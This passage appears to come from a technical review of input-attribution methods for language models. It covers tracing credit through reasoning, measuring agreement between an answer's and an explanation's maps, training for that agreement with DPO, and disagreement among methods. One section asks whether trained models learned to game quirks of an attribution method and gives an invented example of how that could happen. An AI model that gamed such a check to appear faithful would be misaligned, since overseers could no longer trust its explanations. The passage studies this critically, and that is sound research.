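Several recent methods follow the credit back through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compute a map for every generated token and join the maps into a network. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each token's incoming credit adds up to 1. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s credit that goes to the earlier token $j$, the total influence along all routes is

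$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers routes through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because tokens can influence only later tokens.

The usual alternative adds up the direct prompt scores and discards the credit on generated tokens. Walker and Ewetz compared the two approaches with five attribution methods. Tracing did better in all 80 of their main deletion comparisons. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, it also spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. But tracing sets negative scores to zero, which hides any evidence that counted against a token and makes high cosines easier to reach, as with the unsigned maps of T5.

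Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, saves time by working with whole stretches of text. It first assigns credit for the answer to the prompt and reasoning tokens. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the credit they received, and adds the resulting prompt scores to those from the first step. For a target of 5,000 tokens, this takes under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest alternative they tested. On a task that required following a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while no other method exceeded 26%. Its scores measure how much of a token's internal representation reaches the target. Pan and colleagues distinguish this from a direct causal effect and use deletion tests to check whether the scores predict that effect.

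The number of routes a method follows can decide which features look important. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap in an image influences the model's answer through words in its reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". Of the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest route, and 2nd by the sum of all routes. The paper's formula resembles Walker and Ewetz's, but it includes a parameter that sets the weight of longer routes, whose value can also change the ranking.

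Attention weights can also serve as the links between tokens. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces routes through them to the answer, but the method requires the answer to be in one identifiable place in the text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences instead of tokens and found that a few, typically ones in which the model makes a plan or backtracks, have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows.

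Another way to credit the prompt for its influence on the reasoning is to include the reasoning in the target. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the summed log-probability of a complete response. It replaces the prompt tokens of interest with end-of-sequence tokens, measures the change in the sum, and divides that change among the replaced tokens so that their scores add up to it exactly. The scores are signed, so a word that made the response less likely gets a negative score. In deletion tests on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. But a long chain of reasoning can dominate the sum, so a word that mattered only for the final answer may hardly show up in the map.

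### What this means for comparing an answer with an explanation

An answer and its explanation are different outputs, so their maps have different targets. Investigators can use the same score and the same eligible features for both, but they must still decide how to combine the tokens of each output and how to treat the answer, which is part of the explanation prompt.

An answer may be a single token, while the explanations that Admoni and colleagues collected could run to 400 tokens. They attributed the sum of the token log-probabilities for both answers and explanations. *TokenShapley* (2025) likewise adds up the Shapley values of the response tokens, whereas *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages AttnLRP scores over the response and discards any credit assigned to generated tokens. Summing and plain averaging give the same measured agreement, because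 dividing every score by the number of tokens changes neither the cosine nor the ranking. Rescaling the scores for each response token before averaging, as CC-SHAP does, can change agreement.

Suppose an answer depends only on "friends". For one token of its explanation, "friends" scores 8 and "people" scores 0. For each of four minor tokens, "friends" scores 0 and "people" scores 1. The scores sum to (8, 4), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the answer's map. If every token counts equally, the explanation's map is proportional to (1, 4) and the cosine falls to 0.24. If the answer had depended on "people" instead, equal weighting would have raised the cosine from 0.45 to 0.97.

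Some researchers avoid combining tokens. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the input for one target token at a time, and in one of their tests they explain only the first token of the answer. This is reasonable when the answer is "leaves", but the first token of an explanation is often a word such as "The". At the other extreme, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat the response $r$ as a unit. They score the prompt token at position $\mu$ by

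$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(r \mid \text{full prompt})}{p(r \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})} .$$

The denominator is an average over every token that could stand in that position, with each token weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The same definition works for an answer and an explanation of any length, but tokens whose probability depends strongly on the prompt still count for more.

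Unrelated maps can also agree because of which features are included. Suppose the scores for the start marker, "hamburger" and "friends" are (6, 0, 3) in the answer's map and (6, 3, 0) in the explanation's map. The cosine similarity is 0.8 with the marker and 0 without it. Admoni and colleagues exclude punctuation and formatting markers from their maps for the related reason of reducing noise.

The hardest choice is how to treat the answer, which is usually in the prompt when the model writes its explanation. If the investigator holds the answer fixed, the explanation's map shows only what the question adds beyond the answer. T5's explanation of the hamburger question began "having fun", words that a model could take almost entirely from the answer "have fun". The word "friends" might then receive little credit for the explanation even if it had led to the answer. Low agreement between the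 answer's map and the explanation's map would therefore be a poor reason to call such an explanation dishonest.

Tracing credit through the answer has the opposite effect. In another invented case, the answer's map for "hamburger", "friends" and "people" is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The explanation's map assigns (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) directly to these words and the remaining 0.6 to the answer. The cosine between the direct scores and the answer's map is 0.61. Passing the 0.6 back to the question in proportion to the answer's map gives (0.22, 0.52, 0.26), which raises the cosine to 0.95 only because it adds a scaled copy of the answer's map to the explanation's. An explanation that only repeated the answer, with no credit assigned directly to the question, would have a cosine of 1.

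The same thing happens in reverse with chain of thought, where the reasoning comes first and tracing adds the reasoning's map to the answer's. Traced maps are useful for finding which parts of a prompt ultimately mattered. Agreement between them is weak evidence that an explanation is honest, because a model that simply builds on its own earlier words will produce much of that agreement.

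## Does the verdict survive a change of attribution method?

After investigators have fixed the attribution target and the features that may receive credit, they still have to choose an attribution method. Two standard methods can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of outputs. In a small invented example, the input has two features, $x = (1, 1)$, the baseline is (0, 0), and the target for the model's answer is

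$$A(x) = 4\min(x_1, 0.5) + x_2 .$$

The first feature raises the answer's score until it reaches half strength and has no effect beyond that point. The model could give either of two explanations, with the targets

$$E(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E'(x) = x_2 .$$

On the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input, the gradient of $A$ with respect to $x_1$ is 4 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 2. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 1 throughout. The answer's map is therefore (2, 1), the same as the map of $E$. The plain gradient is taken only at the input, where $x_1$ no longer has any effect, so it gives the answer the map (0, 1), the same as the map of $E'$.

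| Method | Map of A | Map of E | Map of E′ | Cosine of A and E | Cosine of A and E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |

An investigator using Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline would accept $E$ and reject $E'$, while one using the gradient would do the opposite. With Spearman's correlation, the scores of 1 and 0.45 in the first two rows become 1 and −1. Changing only the baseline of Integrated Gradients, as in the last row, is enough to favour $E'$.

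All three rows are correct calculations. "The answer relied on $x_1$" could mean that $x_1$ helped raise the answer's score above its baseline value, or that a slight change to $x_1$ would still alter that score.

### Two language models, two methods

Admoni and colleagues' data show the same kind of reversal in real language models. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB) contains more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, along with their attribution maps. Its 21,445 questions come from four multiple-choice datasets: ECQA (common sense, 10,882 questions), ARC Easy (school science, 5,197), ARC Challenge (school science, 2,590) and CODAH (sentence completion, 2,776). The answer count apparently includes each question four times, once for each combination of two models and two attribution methods.

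The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, small open models that Meta released in 2024. Each model chose an answer, received the prompt "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly." and wrote five explanations, which differed because the model sampled its words at random. Admoni and colleagues computed maps with LIME, using 500 altered copies of each input, and with Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), a version of Integrated Gradients. They ran LIG with an embedding baseline and 25 steps. They ruled out CC-SHAP because running it on 428,000 explanations would take a single machine more than three years.

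On ECQA, which model scores as more self-consistent depends on both the attribution method and the similarity measure. The scores below are averages over the five explanations.

| Method | Measure | 8B model | 3B model | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Spearman | 0.185 | 0.223 | 3B |
| LIME | Cosine | 0.082 | 0.017 | 8B |
| LIG | Spearman | 0.417 | 0.387 | 8B |
| LIG | Cosine | 0.017 | 0.023 | 3B |

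Both ARC datasets show the same pattern in all four rows. CODAH can't be used to confirm it because the 8B model's scores under LIG are missing. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gaps between scores are much larger than the stated margins. On the tenth of ECQA that Admoni and colleagues set aside for testing, the Spearman scores were 0.182 and 0.225 under LIME and 0.425 and 0.367 under LIG, with margins of 0.004 or less.

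The ranking of datasets also changes with the attribution method. By Spearman's correlation, both models' explanations are more consistent on ECQA than on either ARC set under LIME, but less consistent under LIG. A developer trying to find which kind of question produces the least trustworthy explanations would reach opposite conclusions depending on the method used.

The two methods did not run on quite the same systems. Admoni and colleagues used Meta's original release for LIG and a speed-optimised build by Unsloth for LIME. They describe the weights as identical and the differences in decoding as minor, but the 8B model answered 71.1% of ECQA questions correctly in the LIME runs and 66.5% in the LIG runs, so its answers must have differed on at least 4.6% of the questions. The builds could account for some of the contrast between methods, but not for the contrast between the Spearman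 and cosine scores for LIME, which come from the same maps of the same outputs.

The LIG scores are also odd because their rank correlations are moderate, around 0.4, while their cosines are close to zero. A few very large scores can dominate a cosine, whereas a rank correlation gives every word equal weight. The most likely explanation is that most words keep roughly the same order in the two maps, but the largest scores do not match. People usually have these largest scores in mind when they say that an answer and an explanation rest on the same evidence.

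### Is the wider spread of Spearman scores informative?

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman's correlation because it varies more among the five explanations of an answer. For the 8B model on ECQA under LIME, Spearman's correlation averages 0.05 for the worst explanation and 0.32 for the best, while the cosine ranges only from 0.077 to 0.087. They illustrate the difference with a question that the 3B model answered with "windy". The highest-scoring explanation (0.25) was correct and was about wind filling sails, while the lowest-scoring one (0.08) was mostly about calm seas.

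The example is persuasive, but a wide spread alone doesn't show that a measure is good. If the scores contain some noise, the best of five will exceed the worst even when all five explanations are equally good. LIME adds its own noise because it draws its altered copies at random. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran LIME ten times on each of 300 news articles and measured the distance between the resulting maps. The average distance fell from 0.047 with 25 copies to 0.012 with 300, so using more copies reduces the noise but does not remove it.

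The narrow range of the cosine also suggests that much of the variation in Spearman's correlation may come from reordering among words with small scores, where noise matters most. If the largest scores had changed much from one explanation to the next, the cosine would probably have changed too. LIG has a smaller gap between the worst and best explanation, from 0.34 to 0.49. Because LIG draws no random copies, this gap must come from the explanations themselves, although it could reflect their length or phrasing as well as their quality.

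LIG has a different numerical weakness, which is that it can be inaccurate with too few steps along the path. Müller and colleagues tested 20 text classifiers and called a number of steps sufficient if the next larger setting cut the remaining error by less than half. For Integrated Gradients, 25 steps were sufficient for only one classifier and 100 steps for 18. These numbers may not apply to the Llama models, which are much larger, but they are a reason to repeat an analysis like the PSCB with more steps before attributing every difference to the methods' definitions.

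Admoni and colleagues also checked whether self-consistency is related to correctness. Under LIME, the average scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by at most 0.011, with neither group consistently higher. As with CC-SHAP, a high score therefore doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

### Choosing the best of five explanations

A user might want only the most faithful of several explanations, not a model's average score. Admoni and colleagues tested whether LIME and LIG would pick the same one. For each of 10,880 ECQA questions, they used each method to rank the five explanations by their agreement with the answer. The two rankings had the same explanation in first place about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this "moderate agreement".

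Two rankings with nothing to do with each other would give the same figures. The explanation that LIME ranks first has a one-in-five chance of being first in a random order, which is 0.2. Each of LIME's top three has a three-in-five chance of landing in the other top three, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(3 \times \frac{3}{5}\right) = 0.6 .$$

The result is the same if "top three" means that LIME's top-ranked explanation is among LIG's top three. The rounded figures cannot show a slight departure from chance, which exact figures could reveal with so many questions. The published figures are no evidence that one method's top-ranked explanation helps to predict the other's.

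The methods could measure related things and still disagree. If LIME's ranking of five similar explanations is mostly noise, no other method could match it, and a second run of LIME might not match it either. Running each method twice would show how much agreement is possible. Admoni and colleagues describe the explanations as the same set, but if the two builds generated different texts for some questions, part of the mismatch would come from ranking different explanations.

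### Training for agreement under one method

The strongest evidence on whether a verdict carries over comes from a training experiment. Admoni and colleagues took the five explanations of each answer, labelled the one with the highest Spearman score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In its standard form, DPO minimises

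$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred explanation, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. Nothing in the formula refers to attribution maps, which influence training only through the choice of pairs.

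They trained separate models on LIME and LIG preferences. The table gives average Spearman scores on ECQA when the trained model writes both the answer and the explanation and is tested with the same attribution method used to train it.

| Model | Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | LIME | 0.182 | 0.206 |
| 8B | LIG | 0.425 | 0.437 |
| 3B | LIME | 0.225 | 0.247 |
| 3B | LIG | 0.367 | 0.419 |

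Agreement rose in every row, but the gains are modest. Picking whichever of the untrained 8B model's five explanations scores highest under LIME would give an average of 0.313, well above the 0.206 that training achieved. The percentages can make the gains sound larger. The paper describes the 8B model's worst-case score on ARC-Easy under LIME as nearly doubling, with a gain of 92.6%, but the score went from −0.019 to 0.018, and both values are close to no agreement.

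The gains were usually smaller when the trained model served as a separate explainer, explaining only answers that the original model had given. Part of the improvement seems to depend on the answer's map changing too, so it can't all be attributed to the explanation moving closer to what the original answer depended on.

Training on rejected explanations as well as preferred ones turned out to be necessary. When Admoni and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model only on the preferred explanations, its average Spearman score under LIME fell from 0.182 to 0.107.

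The improvement carried over to new questions. Models trained on ECQA or ARC-Easy scored 9.5% to 14.3% higher on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, again under LIME and with the trained model writing both outputs. Accuracy on the datasets used for training fell by at most 1.5% in relative terms, but the 8B model's accuracy on CODAH fell from 81.3% to 77.7% after training on ECQA. There was little evidence of improvement in a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its worst-case Spearman score rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and its median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

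The training hardly changed how convincing the explanations looked, whatever it changed in the attribution maps. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the ratings averaged 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

### The gains do not transfer to another method

If training had made the explanations depend more on whatever the answers depended on, we might expect other attribution methods to show some of the improvement. Admoni and colleagues used LIME to score the models trained on LIG preferences. The table gives the average Spearman scores.

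| Test questions | Model | Untrained | Trained on ECQA | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 8B | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.181 |
| ECQA | 3B | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| ARC-Easy | 8B | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| ARC-Easy | 3B | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.175 |

In the eight comparisons with an untrained model, four values rose and four fell, none by more than 0.005, about the size of the stated margins. The cosine scores also showed four small rises and four small falls.

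The 3B model on ECQA is the most informative case because training raised its LIG score from 0.367 to 0.419, the largest gain in the earlier table. Under LIME, its score fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.192. The 8B model is less informative because its gain under LIG was only about 0.01.

The transfer test probably used only 250 questions per dataset, since every accuracy reported for it is a multiple of 0.4%. A gain of 0.02, the size that LIME training produced on ECQA, should still have been noticeable. Admoni and colleagues give figures only for the direction in the table, but they report that models trained on LIME preferences likewise showed no reliable gains under LIG, and they mention a further evaluation with a sampling version of SHAP.

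They conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions and that each method captures a different notion of importance. They advise practitioners to choose the method whose assumptions fit their purpose, which is reasonable for someone who can say beforehand what "relied on" should mean. The data therefore support the claim that the explanations became more self-consistent under LIG, but not the general claim that they became more self-consistent.

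### Did training exploit quirks of the method?

Training rewarded only Spearman's correlation, yet cosine similarity also rose, by as much as 92.8%. Admoni and colleagues cite this to reject the less charitable reading that the models learned to produce explanations that suit quirks of one attribution method. They argue that a model that exploited noise in the method would have lowered cosine similarity.

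The 92.8% increase is from about 0.011 to 0.021, for the worst explanations of the 3B model on ECQA under LIME. More importantly, both measures use the same two maps, so both can rise if a quirk of the attribution method makes those maps more alike.

Suppose three words contribute (1, 3, 2) to an answer and (1, 2, 3) to its explanation, and the attribution method wrongly adds 4 to the first word's score whenever an output opens with the letter of the chosen option. The answer opens with the letter, so its map is (5, 3, 2). The explanation at first does not, so its map is (1, 2, 3). Training then teaches the model to open its explanations with the letter, and the explanation's map becomes (5, 2, 3).

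| | Cosine before | Cosine after | Spearman before | Spearman after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method with the quirk | 0.74 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Method without it | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both measures improve under the flawed method, although the words contribute exactly what they did before. A method without the flaw shows no change. The transfer test shows the same pattern.

A model could raise Spearman's correlation by reshuffling words with tiny scores, but that would leave the cosine almost unchanged. The rise in cosine is therefore some evidence against this way of gaming the similarity measure, but it doesn't address the original charge of gaming the attribution method.

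A gain that fails to transfer to another attribution method may still be real. In the example at the start, suppose that training replaced explanation $E'$ with $E$. Agreement with the answer would rise from 0.45 to 1 under Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline and fall from 1 to 0.45 under the gradient. The model's explanation would have changed, in a way that counts as an improvement under one method's definition of importance. Distinguishing such a change from an artefact requires evidence from outside the maps, such as how the answer and the explanation respond to changes in the question's wording.

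### Method swaps in other comparisons

Few other studies compute attribution maps for two outputs with several methods. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) does, though it is not about explanations. It tests whether the same earlier words matter for a language model's prediction of the next word and for how well the model's internal activity predicts the brain activity of people reading *Harry Potter*. It takes the words with the highest attribution for each target and measures their overlap with intersection over union, the number of words in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

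Under Integrated Gradients, the most important words for the two targets were almost completely different when the top groups contained less than 10% of the words. Input times gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, gave the same result. Another finding did not hold under SmoothGrad, which produced similar behaviour for all the models. The small overlap between the targets' top words is not very surprising, since two unrelated rankings would also have an intersection over union of only about 5% when each top group contains 10% of the words. All three methods use gradients, so they may share weaknesses that LIME or occlusion would reveal.

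Müller and colleagues compared models instead of outputs, and repeated the comparison with five attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. On each of four datasets, they trained up to 100 small neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy. These networks gave nearly indistinguishable outputs. For each pair of networks, the researchers used the same method to compute both networks' maps on the inputs where both chose the same label, then measured how far apart the maps were.

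Whether two networks appeared to solve the task in the same way depended on both the attribution method and the similarity measure. Top-*k* overlap and Euclidean distance usually gave quite different results, and which showed the greater difference varied with the dataset and the method. On the simpler datasets, gradient-based methods combined with Euclidean distance made the networks look alike, while top-*k* overlap usually made them look different. Comparing the measures requires some caution, because Müller and colleagues had to rescale the distances for LIME and SHAP by the largest value they observed. They still conclude that practitioners should not rely on either type of measure alone, and the PSCB results for Spearman's correlation and cosine support this advice.

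The widest range of scores comes from comparing two inputs. For the same task as in E-SNLI, Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual models a pair of English sentences and the same pair in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French. They matched each English word with its translation, added up the scores where one English word corresponded to several foreign ones, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two maps. For gradient-based methods, they combined the scores of a word's coordinates into one number by either averaging them or taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

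| Method | Averaged coordinates | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Input times gradient | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |

| Method with one score per word | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.23 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.04 |

The models would seem to use almost unrelated words in the two languages under LIME, but much the same words under input times gradient with summed squares. The step that reduces a word's coordinates to one score matters as much as the method. If the coordinates are 3 and −3, their average is 0 and the root of their summed squares is 4.2, so the word is irrelevant in one map and important in the other.

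Zaman and Belinkov use the correlation to judge the attribution methods and draw neither conclusion about the models. They assume that a multilingual model relies on corresponding words in both languages, so they consider a method less faithful if it gives different maps for a sentence and its translation. Studies of self-consistency instead assume that the method is sound and use the correlation to judge the model. A low correlation could come from an unfaithful method or an inconsistent model, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

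The study's data suggest that agreement depends on both the attribution method and the models' ability in each language. The choice of method changed the scores from near zero to 0.72. The study also included Thai, Swahili and Urdu, on which the models performed worst, and agreement with the English maps was lower for the languages that the models handled badly. Across the seven languages, the correlation between task performance and agreement was 0.83.

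## How often do attribution methods disagree about a single output, and why?

Attribution methods give different maps of the same output, so a conclusion about two outputs can change with the method. The best-known study is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues released in 2022 and published in revised form in 2024. They began by asking 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their daily work, at three American technology and finance companies, what they count as disagreement. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results conflict. The researchers recruited through explainability groups and mailing lists, so the 84% can't be generalized to all practitioners.

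The 25 interviewees judged disagreement in four ways. Twenty-one relied mainly on which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen compared the sign of each score, 18 the order of the top features, and 16 the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the scores themselves, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not comparable, since LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides a total among the features.

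### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four are top-*k* overlap and its stricter versions, which rank features by absolute score. The other two compare how the maps order any set of features the user selects. Suppose two maps of a loan decision give income, debt, age and savings the scores (5, −3, 2, 1) and (−6, −2, 3, 1). The table uses *k* = 3 for the first four measures and all four features, ordered by absolute score, for the last two.

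| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top *k* that both maps include | 1 |
| Sign agreement | share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that both include at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both include with the same sign and rank | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation of the selected features | 0.8 |
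| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

Income counts in favour of the loan in one map and against it in the other. One interviewee described the same kind of conflict, over a bankruptcy, as "a clear disagreement". Only the two measures that use signs detect this kind of conflict.

### How often the maps conflicted

The researchers applied six methods: the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for masked inputs. They increased the number of samples until the maps stopped changing noticeably, so sampling noise should explain little of their results.

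| Dataset | Task | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | classify 4,937 defendants as high or low risk | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, two tree-based models |
| German Credit | classify 1,000 loan applicants as high or low risk | 20 | the same four |
| AG News | assign sentences to one of four news topics | words | LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order |
| ImageNet | recognise objects in images | pixels or image segments | ResNet-18, an image classifier |

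For the neural network trained on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Chance accounts for part of this. With *k* = 5, any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, and two unrelated maps would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, close to the 0.75 below which Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial. Their average rank agreement would be only 0.14.

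Rank correlation, computed over all seven features, varied widely between defendants. Fourteen of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad still agreed strongly and consistently, as did input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other.

Disagreement was similar or stronger on German Credit, and similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression. The researchers suggest that complex models are harder to summarise with one score per feature. The number of features seems to matter less. In a further test on datasets with 7 to 128 features, disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest.

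Conflicts were more severe for text. With *k* = 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because a word that moves from third to fourth place counts as a complete mismatch. Feature agreement is less strict and reached 0.61 for the gradient and input times gradient, compared with about 0.25 by chance. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's 0.113.

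On images, agreement ranged from high to almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each picture and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues attribute the contrast to feature size, which is plausible, but the two comparisons also used different methods.

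### How practitioners chose between conflicting maps

In a second study, 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, each saw five pairs of maps of COMPAS predictions. They said the maps mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. Krishna and colleagues selected the examples, so this figure is not an estimate of how often methods disagree. Their descriptions of the selection also conflict. In the main text, they say they chose examples with high disagreement, but in an appendix they say they chose those with the highest rank correlation.

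When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Otherwise, they chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it and input times gradient in 7%. Their reasons had little to do with the model being explained. In a third of their explanations, participants cited a method's theory or publication date, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

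Another 32% said one map matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant noticed that a map gave weight only to age and race and took this as a possible sign of biased data. People who prefer intuitive maps are likely to discard such warnings.

The paper also reports that 86% of respondents either used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements in their own work or did not know how to resolve them. That percentage covers only the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two proposed measuring how well each map fits the model.

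### Five choices behind a map

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that an attribution method makes, often without its user noticing.

| Choice | Question | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP and other Shapley methods |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | By what route does the baseline become the input? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
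| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | How does credit pass back through the network? | layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT |

DeepLIFT and LRP start from the output and propagate credit backward one layer at a time. DeepLIFT does this by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline, also called the reference.

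Changing only the value function can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two features average zero and are always equal in the data. At the input (1, 1), replacing absent features with zero gives the Shapley map (1, 0), which describes the model's arithmetic. If the investigator instead infers an absent feature from the one that is present, the map is (½, ½), because it describes which information predicts the model's output, and $x_2$ predicts it as well as $x_1$ does.

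The choice of path also changes the attributions. For the product $x_1x_2$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5). A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives (0, 1), because the product stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to increase. Both maps sum to 1. Conservation rules differ even for a single neuron. If a neuron adds inputs of 3 and −1 to get 2, a proportional rule assigns (3, −1), whereas a rule that passes back only positive contributions assigns (2, 0).

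### Changing the baseline reorders the features

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement arises from how methods measure an effect, more than from differences in quality. They trained a neural network on data that they had generated from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the features have means of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. They sort attribution methods into four groups: those that measure sensitivity, those with a fixed reference (usually zero), those with a reference that the user chooses, and those that use Shapley values to compare a prediction with the average prediction. The next table applies a method from each group to the formula itself, without the noise, at the input (1.2, 2.5, 1.5, 1).

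| Method | Compared with | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | zero | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | zero | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | feature means | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | average output | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients differ only in the baseline. $X_2$ ranks first when the baseline is zero and last when it is the mean, because its value of 2.5 contributes a lot compared with zero but little compared with its mean of 2. Both maps satisfy completeness, and Spearman's correlation between them is −0.2.

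Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found that methods ranked features differently. But when they correlated each feature's scores across defendants, most methods agreed closely, except those based on the plain gradient. Both results can hold, as in the example, where the score of $X_2$ is $x_2$ with the zero baseline and $x_2 - 2$ with the mean baseline. These scores correlate perfectly across many inputs, but subtracting 2 can move the feature from the top of a map to the bottom.

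### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account of the same problem. They show that eight attribution methods all approximate the model near one input $x_0$ by a linear function $g$, whose weights supply the map:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi) .$$

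Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits the model $f$ at the changed input, by comparing either their outputs or their slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | $g$ must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | input plus noise | outputs |
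| Input times gradient | input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | masked copies, weighted by closeness to the input | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | masked copies, with weights that yield Shapley values | outputs |
| Occlusion | masked copies that single out one feature at a time | outputs |

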